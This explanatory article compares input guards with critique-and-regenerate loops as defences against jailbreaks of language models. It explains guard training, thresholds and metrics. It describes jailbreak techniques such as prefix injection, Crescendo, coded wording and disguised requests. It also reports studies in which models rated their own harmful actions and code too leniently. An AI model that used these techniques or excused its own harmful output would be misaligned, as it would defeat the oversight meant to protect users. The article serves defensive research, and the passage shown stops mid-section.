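# Input guards versus self-critique and regeneration as defences for language and vision-language models

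## What the two defences do and when each one acts

A language model answers written questions with text, and a vision-language model can also take images as part of the question. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as help with making a weapon. The training fails often enough that developers add other defences, including input guards and critique-and-regenerate loops. An input guard is a separate module that judges each request before the model answers it, then passes, blocks or reroutes the request. In a critique-and-regenerate loop, the model writes a draft answer, judges whether the draft is safe, and writes a new one if it isn't. The target model is the one that answers the user and that either defence protects.

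### Why safety training leaves a gap

A jailbreak is a request written to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. The attacker might set the question in a story, put it into code, or dictate the first words of the answer.

*Jailbroken* (2023) traced the success of such requests to two weaknesses in safety training, and later work still relies on this explanation. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards a model both for following instructions and for refusing harmful ones, so an attacker can set these two goals against each other. A "prefix injection" attack, for example, tells the model to begin with a harmless-looking phrase of agreement. Training discourages the model from refusing such an innocent instruction, and a refusal no longer fits after the phrase. The second is mismatched generalization. A model learns language and reasoning from far more data than it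 learns refusal from, so it can understand kinds of requests that its safety training never covered, such as those in a rare language. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested this second explanation by combining attack techniques that a model could resist individually, and reported that the results supported it.

In a 2025 test by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, 86% of a set of advanced jailbreak attempts succeeded against Claude on its own, but only 4.4% succeeded when classifiers screened requests and answers. Training has improved a good deal since. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still fails to refuse about one request in twelve, and OpenAI runs separate classifiers on top of it.

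Finished products, with all their layers of defence, vary even more than the training does. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable jailbreak for each of four leading models. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5. The testers found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best-protected models now take much longer to break, but that it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

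### The path of a request

A chat service receives a request as text, sometimes with an image. It combines the request with everything else the model will read, such as the operator's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and any uploaded files. The target model then produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many services stream the answer, displaying each token as it is produced. Others show the answer only when it is complete.

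An input guard acts after the request arrives and before the target model's answer reaches anyone. It checks only the request, which can include more than the user's message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including search results and files, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

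Self-critique acts after the target model has finished a draft and before the user sees it. The model judges its own draft, using the request as context. A service that uses self-critique cannot stream the draft, because the user would read an unsafe version before the model could replace it.

Other defences act at other points on the path. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) divide the path into six stages: training, input guard, input modification (rewording the request to neutralize it), intervention inside the model as it runs, output refinement and output guard. The critique-and-regenerate loop belongs to output refinement, which they describe as inspecting, revising or rejecting the response.

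Images change what defences at the input and output must handle. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* that images give an attacker more room than text for small, hard-to-detect changes, because text consists of discrete symbols while an image can vary continuously in a great many dimensions.

### A nurse's question in both pipelines

A nurse might ask a general-purpose assistant what dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen) is dangerous for an adult so that she knows when to worry about a patient. Someone planning to harm themselves could type the same question.

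With an input guard, the first thing to happen is a judgement on that sentence. The guard can use its wording and topic, and also the surrounding context if the operator passes it along; an instruction saying that the assistant serves hospital staff would help a lot here. What the guard lacks is the answer. The target model might be about to give sound clinical advice, or to decline politely, and the guard has to decide without knowing which. It can then do one of three things:

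- It passes the request, and the target model answers as if the guard were not there.
- It blocks the request. The nurse gets a stock refusal and the service discards or never starts the answer.
- It reroutes the request, for example to a less capable model.

When a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reroutes it to the weaker Claude Opus 5 and tells the user. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries rerouted, knowing that many were harmless. An update in August 2026 cut the biology reroutes by about 85%, and the company expects clinicians to get more help from the stronger model. Toxicology still goes to Opus 5. The nurse's question involves both clinical care and toxicology, so whether it is rerouted depends on the classifier's exact boundary. If it is flagged, she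 probably still gets an answer from Opus 5.

In a critique-and-regenerate loop, the target model first writes a full draft answer to the same question while the nurse waits. The draft might give the maximum daily dose and the amount above which a patient needs urgent assessment, and warn that early poisoning may cause no symptoms. The model then receives the question and the draft, with an instruction to judge whether the draft is safe. If it judges the draft safe, the service displays it. If not, the model writes another answer. The new answer could keep the clinical threshold, add the number of a poisons service and drop any detail that would mainly help someone trying to cause harm. It could also be a plain refusal, in which case the nurse has waited longer for a refusal that a guard would have given her at once.

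Self-critique has better evidence than the input guard because it examines the draft the user would receive, but the draft adds no evidence about who is asking. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from someone planning a celebration, doing a school project or building explosives. In response to this problem, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with more attention to the safety of its output. This makes guessing the user's intent less important but does not eliminate the need for it, since the same facts can be useful to one reader and dangerous in the hands of another.

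An answer can also mislead when it is read without the request. Anthropic describes a jailbreak that used "food flavorings" as code for chemical reagents. The answer looked like cookery to a classifier that saw nothing else, but its meaning was much easier to recognise alongside the request, which set up the code. Anthropic therefore replaced its separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request. A self-critique has the same advantage if its prompt includes both.

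### Timing, critic and remedy

The nurse's two pipelines differ in when the check happens, who performs it and what follows a flag. A designer can choose each of these separately, but writers on the subject often combine them, as if a check after generation had to be a self-check, or a self-check had to end in a rewrite.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after generation, though these categories overlap a little. OpenAI's developer documentation describes two ways to run an input guard. In "blocking" mode, the main model waits for the guard's verdict. The guard can also run in parallel with the main model, which saves time but risks wasted work. A parallel guard still judges only the request, whereas a true check during generation also judges the partial answer. SENTINEL, a defence presented in *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), runs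 after every N tokens, up to a fixed number of checks. If it finds harm, it stops the answer and appends a refusal.

The critic can be a separate module or the target model, at any of these times. *SelfGrader* (2026) describes a check that the target model itself can perform before generation. The defender puts the request inside a grading prompt and reads a safety score from the numerical scores the model assigns to possible next tokens. The names of the methods do little to show which model acts as the critic. In Self Defense, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the target model judges its own response, while in SelfDefend a second "shadow" model runs alongside the target model, according to Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025) in *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*.

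The simplest remedy after a flag is to withhold the answer. Wang and colleagues define a guardrail as returning either "allow" or "block", and a block replaces the response with a safe stock reply. Commercial services do much the same. An output guard in OpenAI's agent software checks the finished output and raises an error if it finds a problem. Microsoft's content filter returns an error when it rejects a prompt, and when it removes part of an answer it marks the response as filtered. With rerouting or rewriting, the user may still get something useful. The critic in rewriting can be a model other than the target. Mao and colleagues describe two methods from the same researchers. In one, the model assesses and corrects its own output, while the other can use an external model to find and refine unsafe responses.

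| Defence | When it checks | Who checks | What follows a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input guard | Before the answer | Separate module | Refusal or another model |
| Output guard that only blocks | After the draft | Separate module | Refusal |
| Self-check that only blocks | After the draft | Target model | Refusal |
| Critique-and-regenerate loop | After the draft | Target model | New answer |

The two middle rows matter for reading the research because many studies that seem to be about the loop are about only one of them. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) puts checkers such as Llama Guard, a separate model that inspects responses, in one category and Self-Exam, in which the model examines its own responses, in another. Luo and Han tested 15 defences in the three stages they considered easiest to apply, which include output guards but not output refinement. A good result for an output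 guard is evidence that the finished answer contains useful signs of harm. It is weak evidence that the target model would have noticed those signs in its own draft, and no evidence that its second attempt would have been better.

### Counting successes and mistakes

Researchers compare defences mainly by three measures. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that end with a harmful answer reaching the user. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests or answers that a defence flags as harmful. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses to answer.

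Suppose a tester sends 100 attacks to a system with an input guard. The guard passes 20 of them, and the target model refuses 12 of those and answers 8 harmfully, so the attack success rate is 8%. Wang and colleagues also report the pass guardrail rate, which counts only the guard's own misses and is 20% here. The difference matters when comparing studies, because the attack success rate would be higher with the same guard and a more compliant model.

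A self-critique loop can fail by missing a harmful draft or by replacing it with another harmful response. If the same target model receives the same 100 attacks without the guard, it might write 40 harmful drafts. Suppose self-critique catches 30 of them, but 3 of the 30 replacements are still harmful. The 10 missed drafts and 3 harmful replacements give an attack success rate of 13%, assuming that no safe draft turns harmful on revision. A guard that blocks cannot add harmful replacements because it doesn't write any.

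Suppose the guard blocks 27 of the 900 harmless requests, a false positive rate of 3%. The target model refuses another 9 on its own, so 36 requests go unanswered and over-refusal is 4%. In the loop, the same 9 drafts are refusals, and the self-critique wrongly flags 45 other drafts, a false positive rate of 5%. But 36 of those 45 rewrites still answer the question, so only 18 requests are refused and over-refusal is 2%. The loop therefore produces more false positives than the guard but refuses fewer harmless requests. Rerouting can also produce a false positive without an over-refusal, as when the guard flags the nurse's question and a weaker model answers it well.

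Attack success rates also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. Luo and Han distinguish the average success rate over all attempts from the share of harmful goals that the attacker achieves at least once. If someone makes five attempts at each of 100 goals and 40 of the 500 attempts succeed, the average is 8%. If those 40 successes are spread over 25 goals, the attacker has still achieved 25% of the goals. Luo and Han also tested plain harmful requests, without a clever attack. Vicuna, an early open model with weak safety training, complied at least once on 58% of the goals within 5 tries and on 98% within 80. For Claude Sonnet 4, the share rose from 5% to 9%.

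## Building a guard that screens requests

To build an input guard, a developer writes a policy, chooses a type of guard, gathers requests for training and testing, and sets a threshold. The developer also decides what happens when the guard flags a request and how much of the conversation the guard receives. These choices depend on each other. For example, a guard that needs retraining after each policy change is a poor match for a policy that changes every month.

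### Writing the policy

The policy defines which requests the guard should flag. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists nine categories for requests, including violence, self-harm, personal information and attempts to override the target model's instructions. The policy also has to distinguish asking when an overdose becomes dangerous from asking for help to cause one, preferably with examples of both, because a category name alone would not be enough to decide whether to flag the nurse's question about paracetamol.

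OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how to write a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that receives the policy together with each request. The guide recommends four parts: instructions for the output, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and short examples close to the boundary. It also advises writers to avoid words like "generally", state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a person. OpenAI's early testing suggested that 400 to 600 tokens was the best length, although the model can handle about 10,000.

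Most guards never receive the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers usually label thousands of examples according to the policy, and the classifier infers the rule from the labels. Changing the rule then means retraining the classifier. With a guard that takes the policy as input, the developer only edits the text. Shieldstral, an open guard that the French company Mistral released in August 2026, also takes the policy as input. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* says the developer writes the policy as a yes/no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence. The guard then computes a score by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next token.

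### Filters and guards that only output a label

The simplest guards match keywords or fixed patterns. They are fast and predictable, but they miss coded language and can't distinguish a threat from a joke.

A perplexity filter blocks requests whose perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the text, is above a cut-off. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. A request whose tokens each had a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20, while a string of random symbols might reach several thousand. The filter helps against GCG, an attack that appends a computer-optimized and usually unreadable string to a harmful request. Wang and colleagues consider the method limited to attacks of that kind, and a jailbreak in fluent English would have normal perplexity.

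A more capable guard uses a small text encoder, which converts the whole request into a list of numbers, and a final layer that converts those into a score. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 has versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), whereas most guards based on language models have billions.

Researchers usually compare guards by F1, which combines recall, the share of harmful requests that the guard flags, with precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here multiplied by 100. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) list F1 scores of 8.5 and 41.2 for the larger Prompt Guard on two tests of harmful requests, and about 77 on both for the larger Llama Guard 3. Prompt Guard's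 low scores mostly show that it is unsuited to screening for harmful topics. Meta designed it to detect attempts to override a model's instructions, and a plain request for bomb-making advice contains no such attempt.

Llama Guard and WildGuard are language models fine-tuned (trained further on a specific task) to output labels. Llama Guard receives the conversation and a list of hazard categories, then outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and the codes of any violated categories. WildGuard's labels indicate whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

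### Guards that reason before deciding

The guard in *GuardReasoner* (2025) writes out an analysis before it gives its label. To train it, the developers gave GPT-4 each example with the correct answer and asked for detailed reasoning steps. The guard learned to reproduce the steps and the answer. A second round of training taught it to prefer reasoning that led to correct answers over reasoning that led to incorrect ones.

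The analysis runs to about 270 tokens, which the guard produces one at a time. CoLaGuard avoids most of that work by moving the reasoning into the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes internally at each step. Normally a language model uses its hidden state to choose a token, then takes that token as its next input. CoLaGuard skips the token and feeds back the hidden state itself, blended with an average of the likely next tokens. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, trained it in stages:

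1. The model learns to write its reasoning in full.
2. Training replaces the first written step with a hidden-state step, then the first two, and so on up to six.
3. A final stage removes any written reasoning that remains, and the model goes from six hidden steps straight to its label.

They chose six because about 80% of the training examples had no more than six reasoning steps. CoLaGuard ran 12.9 times as fast as GuardReasoner and had similar accuracy.

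In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a guard that varies its number of hidden steps. After each step, it computes the probability that it has finished reasoning, and it stops once that probability passes a set level. The version with 8 billion parameters needed 1.6 steps on average. A separate small model can write an explanation afterwards for auditing, although Liu and colleagues warn that a fluent explanation can support a wrong verdict. The guard built by Islam and colleagues avoids sequential steps by appending 32 trained tokens to the request and processing them all in a single pass. Some of the tokens are for a harmless interpretation, some are for a harmful one, and the rest are for comparing the two.

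Liu and colleagues measured several guards on the same requests, with these results:

| Guard | Form of reasoning | Request F1 | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | None | 68.80 | 29 ms |
| WildGuard, 7B | None | 77.81 | 74 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, loose mode | None | 83.72 | 64 ms |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | Written | 80.98 | 792 ms |
| CoLaGuard, 8B | Hidden | 79.39 | 59 ms |
| RealGuard, 8B | Hidden | 82.82 | 57 ms |

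RealGuard is more accurate than GuardReasoner and about 14 times as fast, so there is little reason to write out the reasoning for every request. A request guard may not need reasoning at all, since Qwen3Guard, which only outputs labels, has the highest score in the table. RealGuard beats Qwen3Guard on the average of all three verdicts, 84.91 to 84.50, but two of those verdicts concern the response, which an input guard doesn't receive.

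Liu and colleagues also trained versions of RealGuard on labels alone. With 3 billion parameters, the label-only version scored 81.33 on requests and the full method scored 81.24. With 8 billion, the label-only version scored 81.56 and the full method 83.64. Even the label-only versions had already learned from written reasoning, because all of these versions started from GuardReasoner.

### Separating reflection from fine-tuning

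*Reflect-Guard* (Lin, You and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it starts from a guard with no reasoning training. Lin, You and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 1,000 examples to write a short reflection on the intent behind a request before judging it. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reflections for training. They then tested five versions on 1,699 requests, some of which hid a harmful aim behind role-play or fiction. The last column below follows from the precision and recall they report.

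| Version of Llama Guard 3 | F1 | Recall on disguised requests | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.0 | 51.3% | 5% |
| Told to reflect, no training | 76.1 | 48.7% | 5% |
| Trained on labels only | 86.0 | 84.5% | 10% |
| Trained on reflections written without the correct label | 83.6 | 84.8% | 12% |
| Trained on reflections written with the correct label | 84.2 | 92.1% | 15% |

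Asking the untrained guard to reflect did not improve its performance. Training on labels alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement on disguised requests and the best overall F1. Training on reflections raised the share of disguised requests caught by another 7.6 percentage points, but it also flagged 1.5 times as many harmless requests as training on labels alone.

Lin and colleagues argue that the guard learned from the reflections to recognize disguises, because it became stricter only on requests with an adversarial framing and more lenient on the others. That seems right, and it also explains the new mistakes. The guard had become more likely to flag role-play and security talk even in harmless requests, so it flagged a story about a hacking competition and a request for an "editor" to review a controversial academic article. A label-only guard with a lower threshold might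 also catch more disguised requests at the same false-positive rate, but the study doesn't test this.

Each version was trained only once, and Lin and colleagues estimate that F1 would vary by one or two points between runs, which could account for the gap between 86.0 and 84.2. Half the training examples also came from the same collection as the test, so some of the gain from labels may come from learning the criteria that collection's annotators used.

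### Open guards from the large laboratories

Alibaba released Qwen3Guard in 2025 in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It classifies requests as safe, controversial or unsafe. Controversial requests are those whose harm depends on the context or on the operator's standards. The guard treats them as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

The Qwen3Guard technical report gives the largest version an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English tests, against 85.8 for WildGuard and 87.0 for PolyGuard, another open guard. That average uses the better of two modes, strict and loose, on each test. With either mode fixed throughout, the average is about 86. An operator has to pick one mode for a given service, so 86 is the fairer figure. It puts Qwen3Guard slightly behind PolyGuard and barely ahead of WildGuard. The choice of mode can matter more than the choice of guard. On ToxicChat, a set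 of real user queries to a chatbot, the same model scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. When given several policies at once, the larger model got every label right for 46.3% of inputs and the smaller one for 43.6%, according to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025). The much larger GPT-5, with reasoning, did so for 43.2%. One wrong label counted as a failure, so these figures understate accuracy on a single policy. Still, a model given a policy does not always apply it correctly. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model takes too much time and computation to run on everything.

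More recent guards are small. Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety has 4 billion. The NVIDIA model, which OpenRouter's *NVIDIA* page dates to June 2026, covers 12 languages and lets the operator turn written reasoning on or off.

Independent rankings can differ greatly from the developers' own. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 open guards on 79,331 texts. Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, catching 84% of the unsafe texts, while the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard caught 25% and Llama Guard 4 caught 33%. But about three-quarters of the unsafe texts, and all of the safe ones, came from a single dataset, which Harsh and colleagues labelled using automatic toxicity scores. The benchmark therefore mostly measures agreement with those scores, and a guard with a narrower policy will do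 badly on it. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), gpt-oss-safeguard outperformed Llama Guard under jailbreak attacks when given a written policy with Llama Guard's hazard categories.

A team with a stable policy and plenty of labelled requests should probably train a label-only guard. If the policy changes often or labelled examples are scarce, a guard that takes the policy as input is a better fit.

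### Gathering requests for training and testing

The Qwen team used 1.19 million examples, 41% of them requests. To create the synthetic part of the data, the team collected seed requests for each policy category and had language models generate more, using keyword lists to vary the wording. Several models then voted on the labels, reaching an F1 above 0.9 against human annotators. The team also translated material into 15 more languages.

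Many of the generated examples came in pairs with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". This pair teaches the guard that "how to make" is harmless, but the guard also needs to learn that "bomb" can be harmless, as in a question about bath bombs or a wartime bombing. The training data therefore needs pairs that keep the alarming word and change the intent. Mistral applied a similar idea to policies by writing sets of easily confused ones and having a language model rewrite safe texts so that each broke one policy but not a similar one.

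The balance of safe and unsafe training examples also affects how strict a guard is. When the Qwen team doubled the proportion of safe examples, the guard moved some borderline requests from unsafe to safe. The team used this effect to train one strict model and one lenient model, and labelled cases "controversial" where the two gave different answers.

A new service may have no record of attacks to learn from. The conference talk *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal* describes a team that started with synthetic harmful requests and used an automated judge to check their labels. After launch, the team ran AI agents that kept inventing attacks against the live guard. The team retrained the guard on the attacks that got through and on legitimate requests it had blocked.

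The test set should be separate from all of this and resemble the service's real traffic. For a hospital assistant, it should include hundreds of ordinary questions about doses, poisons and self-harm.

### Setting the threshold

Many guards can produce a score between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the score at which a request counts as harmful. Suppose a test set has 100 harmful and 900 harmless requests, and the guard scores them like this:

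| Score | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 4 | 780 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 6 | 72 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 60 | 6 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the guard flags 80 harmful requests and 21 harmless ones, for a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2.3%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raises recall to 90% and the false positive rate to 5.3%. On this test set, the change catches 10 more harmful requests and wrongly flags 27 more harmless ones, a trade-off many developers would accept.

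Real traffic usually contains far fewer harmful requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones. At that rate, lowering the threshold catches 100 more of them and wrongly flags about 30,000 more harmless requests, or 300 for each extra catch. This might be worthwhile for a guard against biological weapons, but hardly for one against swearing. A developer can decide what false positive rate is acceptable and choose the threshold with the highest recall within that limit.

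Published precision figures can obscure how often a guard flags safe texts. Harsh and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe, which raised its recall from 47% to 84% and lowered its precision from 89% to 69%. They considered the trade-off justified, but their figures imply that the share of safe texts flagged rose from about 7% to 46%. Precision fell less sharply only because more than half the texts in the benchmark were unsafe.

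### What a flag triggers and how much the guard reads

A guard with a middle category or a continuous score can send uncertain requests to a slower check instead of blocking or rerouting them. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses a small classifier with high recall to pick out anything relevant, and a reasoning model examines only those cases. This arrangement suggests that a three-way label can be practical, though Harsh and colleagues dismiss it on the grounds that a system must either allow or block. Many false positives are acceptable from the small classifier because its flags don't block anyone, so its threshold should be lower than that of a guard whose flags lead directly to refusals.

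How much of a conversation a guard sees also affects what it can detect. Wang and colleagues distinguish guards that examine individual tokens, whole requests or entire sessions. In an attack called Crescendo, the attacker starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards a harmful one, so each message may look acceptable on its own. Context also helps innocent users. A guard can't judge "How much would be too much?" without the earlier messages, which might show that the user was discussing a patient's chart.

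Qwen3Guard receives the dialogue as context but judges the user's latest message. This is a sensible default, since a guard that judged the whole history might keep flagging a user for something said an hour ago. Long conversations take more computation and may differ from the guard's training data, and Liu and colleagues say that RealGuard still needs testing on extended dialogues. Developers should therefore test a guard on conversations as long as those their service will handle.

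### Signs of a badly built guard

A guard that relies on alarming words gives similar scores to harmful and harmless requests that share them. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, EthicalEye, a small encoder, caught 92% of profanity but only 19% of violent content. They suspect that Llama Guard 4 also matches keywords, because it missed far more "implicit" harm than explicit harm. That doesn't fit well with its catching only 12% of profanity, which is the easiest content to find by keyword. A more likely reason it missed so much profanity is that none of its 14 hazard categories covers it. Developers should check whether a guard's policy includes the content it missed before attributing the misses to poor understanding.

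Guards can catch fewer harmful requests when unfamiliar phrasing disguises them. In the Reflect-Guard test, the original Llama Guard 3 caught 79% of the plain harmful requests and 51% of the disguised ones. Even a strong guard can have an unexpected gap. Qwen3Guard caught every harmful request that Harsh and colleagues took from one set of adversarial prompts, but only 55% of those from another. WildGuard caught all the requests from the second set.

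How much a guard's performance varies between languages depends on the test. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that WildGuard's F1 on responses fell from 74.5 in English to 44.4 in Arabic, while Qwen3Guard's hardly changed. In another multilingual comparison, *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports that WildGuard's score fell only from 82.2 to 78.0. An average over many languages can hide a failure in one, so each language a service supports needs its own score.

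A guard can keep giving the old verdicts after its policy changes. To check for this, a developer can keep a set of requests whose correct labels differ between the old and new policies. Guards that take the policy as input need the same check. *GSPR* (2025) examined 80 wrong verdicts from its reasoning guard and found that the guard had misinterpreted the policy in 20. In another 10, the guard's reasoning supported one label but it output the other.

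## Building a loop in which the model critiques and rewrites its answer

An input guard only has to classify its input, but a critique-and-regenerate loop also needs a way to improve a draft that fails its check and a rule for when to stop trying. A basic loop needs no training, only a short program that passes text to and from the target model.

### The loop step by step

For a service that allows at most three drafts, the program works like this:

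1. The target model writes a draft, and the service holds it back.
2. The program gives the target model the request, the draft and the safety policy, and asks whether the draft breaks the policy.
3. If the verdict is "safe", the service shows the draft and the loop ends.
4. If the verdict is "unsafe" and the model has written fewer than three drafts, the program asks for another one, usually with the critique attached.
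5. The new draft goes back to step 2 and gets the same check as the first.
6. If the third draft also fails, the service shows a fixed refusal.

The program should supply the refusal in step 6, because a model that has just written three unsafe drafts may not write a clean refusal. The program also needs a rule for when the critic returns neither "safe" nor "unsafe", which sometimes happens, especially when the draft contains instructions. The cautious choice is to count that as a flag.

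The loop can only correct output that the service has not yet released. An agent, meaning a model that plans and uses tools, may have sent an email or saved a file before it drafts its final answer. In *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a self-check to an agent and attacked it in three ways. The check cut the rate of harmful final answers to 0% under all three attacks, but 94% of the agent's plans were still unsafe under one attack, and 96% of what it stored in memory was unsafe under another. An agent therefore needs a check before each action as well as before the final answer.

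### Where the idea came from

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, had a model criticise its own answers against written principles and then revise them. Anthropic used the revised answers as training data, but the same steps can run while a model is serving users, as Phan, Li and Lei (2025) point out in *Think Twice, Generate Once*. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) recounts how Self-Refine followed in 2023 and repeated the cycle of critique and revision. Self-Refine aimed to improve answers in general, not to make them safer. LLM Self Defense, also from 2023, asked a model whether its finished answer was harmful but did not have it rewrite the answer. The loop above combines Self-Refine's repeated rewriting with LLM Self Defense's check for harm.

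Later tests of the plain self-check gave mixed results. Mia and colleagues ran nine jailbreak methods against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, and found that a self-evaluation defence reduced the average attack success rate from 34% to 18%. Success fell from 62% to 22% for an attack that hides the request in code, but only from 40% to 38% for TAP, which keeps rewording a request and discards the versions that look least promising. The models rarely gave harmful answers to plain harmful requests even without the self-check. With it, the rate fell from 3.7% to 1.6% on the newer Qwen3.5-4B but rose from 2.5% to 3.5% on Llama.

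### Why a model can recognise harm it has just written

A model can write a guide to shoplifting and then label it harmful because writing and judging are different tasks, and many jailbreaks only interfere with the writing. Phan and colleagues cite research showing that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. An attacker who gets the model past those tokens, for instance by dictating an agreeable opening, avoids most of the training's effect. The critique prompt starts a new answer, so the model has no agreeable opening to continue. It also removes the conflict between following instructions and refusing harm, because labelling a text as harmful does both.

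Phan and colleagues measured how likely models were to call their own text harmful. In two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this probability differed widely between harmful and harmless text. The gap was also reasonably large in the base version of Llama, which has had little safety training, so some of the ability to tell harmful text from harmless text seems to come from general training on language.

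Self-critique fails when the model doesn't detect that the draft is harmful. A draft in cipher or disguised as a programming exercise can get past the critic for the same reason the request got past the safety training. Self-critique can also fail because the policy is unclear. Some of the "malicious" test requests that got through in the experiments by Phan and colleagues were about tax shelters or cannabis edibles, and GPT-4o answered those too. These are hard to call failures of the critic, since many policies allow such answers.

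A critique prompt that includes the request also gives the critic any instructions the attacker wrote, such as an order to treat all chemistry as fiction. Leaving the request out avoids this but removes the context that exposes a coded answer, such as the one that called chemical reagents "food flavorings". A developer could run the critique both with and without the request and act on a flag from either, but this adds a second check and produces more false positives.

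### Whether models go easy on their own drafts

Several recent studies suggest that models judge their own output too leniently, though the effect depends heavily on how the developer prompts them. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted the same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in a user's message or in the model's own answer. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in the correction rate when the error is in the model's answer instead of the user's message. For example, a model that corrects 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open models without reasoning training, and the figure for Claude Sonnet 4 was 41.4%.

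The models were usually capable of correcting the error. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after it, the blind spot shrank by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples, which rarely show a model making a mistake and then correcting it.

These results are only loosely about safety. The errors were in arithmetic, logic and facts, and most were planted. When Tsui presented models' own, unplanted errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so most of those misses may have been unrelated to authorship. Tsui's models also had to notice errors without being asked, whereas in a safety loop the model is prompted for a verdict every time.

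Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate the risk or correctness of code, tool use and other output in three formats: in the same response that produced it, in answer to a follow-up question, or in a new conversation where the user presented it. The models often gave better ratings when the conversation implied that the work was their own. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that implemented a malicious instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

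When GPT-5 judged its own code patches, it scored a working patch above a failing one 99% of the time in a new conversation, 92% of the time after a follow-up question and 89% of the time within the same response. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, and letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer did not reliably help. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's patches, the figure was 99% in every format. A developer who tests a critic on another model's drafts could therefore miss the drop in accuracy.

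There is good evidence against the related claim that models prefer their own answers when choosing between two. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suspected that a judge often picks its own wrong answer because the question is hard for it, not because the answer is its own. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model, and counted as self-preference only the extra preference for the judge's own answer. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

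This criticism doesn't apply to Khullar and colleagues, who held the output fixed and changed only the format. Their result also suggests a simple remedy, which is to put the draft in a new conversation as text for review. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends the same separation for reviewing documents. A new conversation doesn't hide the model's style, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found stronger self-preference where judges recognised a text as their own. Still, GPT-5's 99% in a new conversation was for its own patches, so any remaining bias there must have been small.

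### What another draft costs in safety

Even an unbiased critic misses some unsafe drafts, and each new draft gives it another chance to miss one. Suppose 40% of drafts are unsafe, and the critic misses 10% of those and never flags a safe draft. If the service refuses at the first flag, an unsafe answer gets through 4% of the time (0.4 × 0.1).

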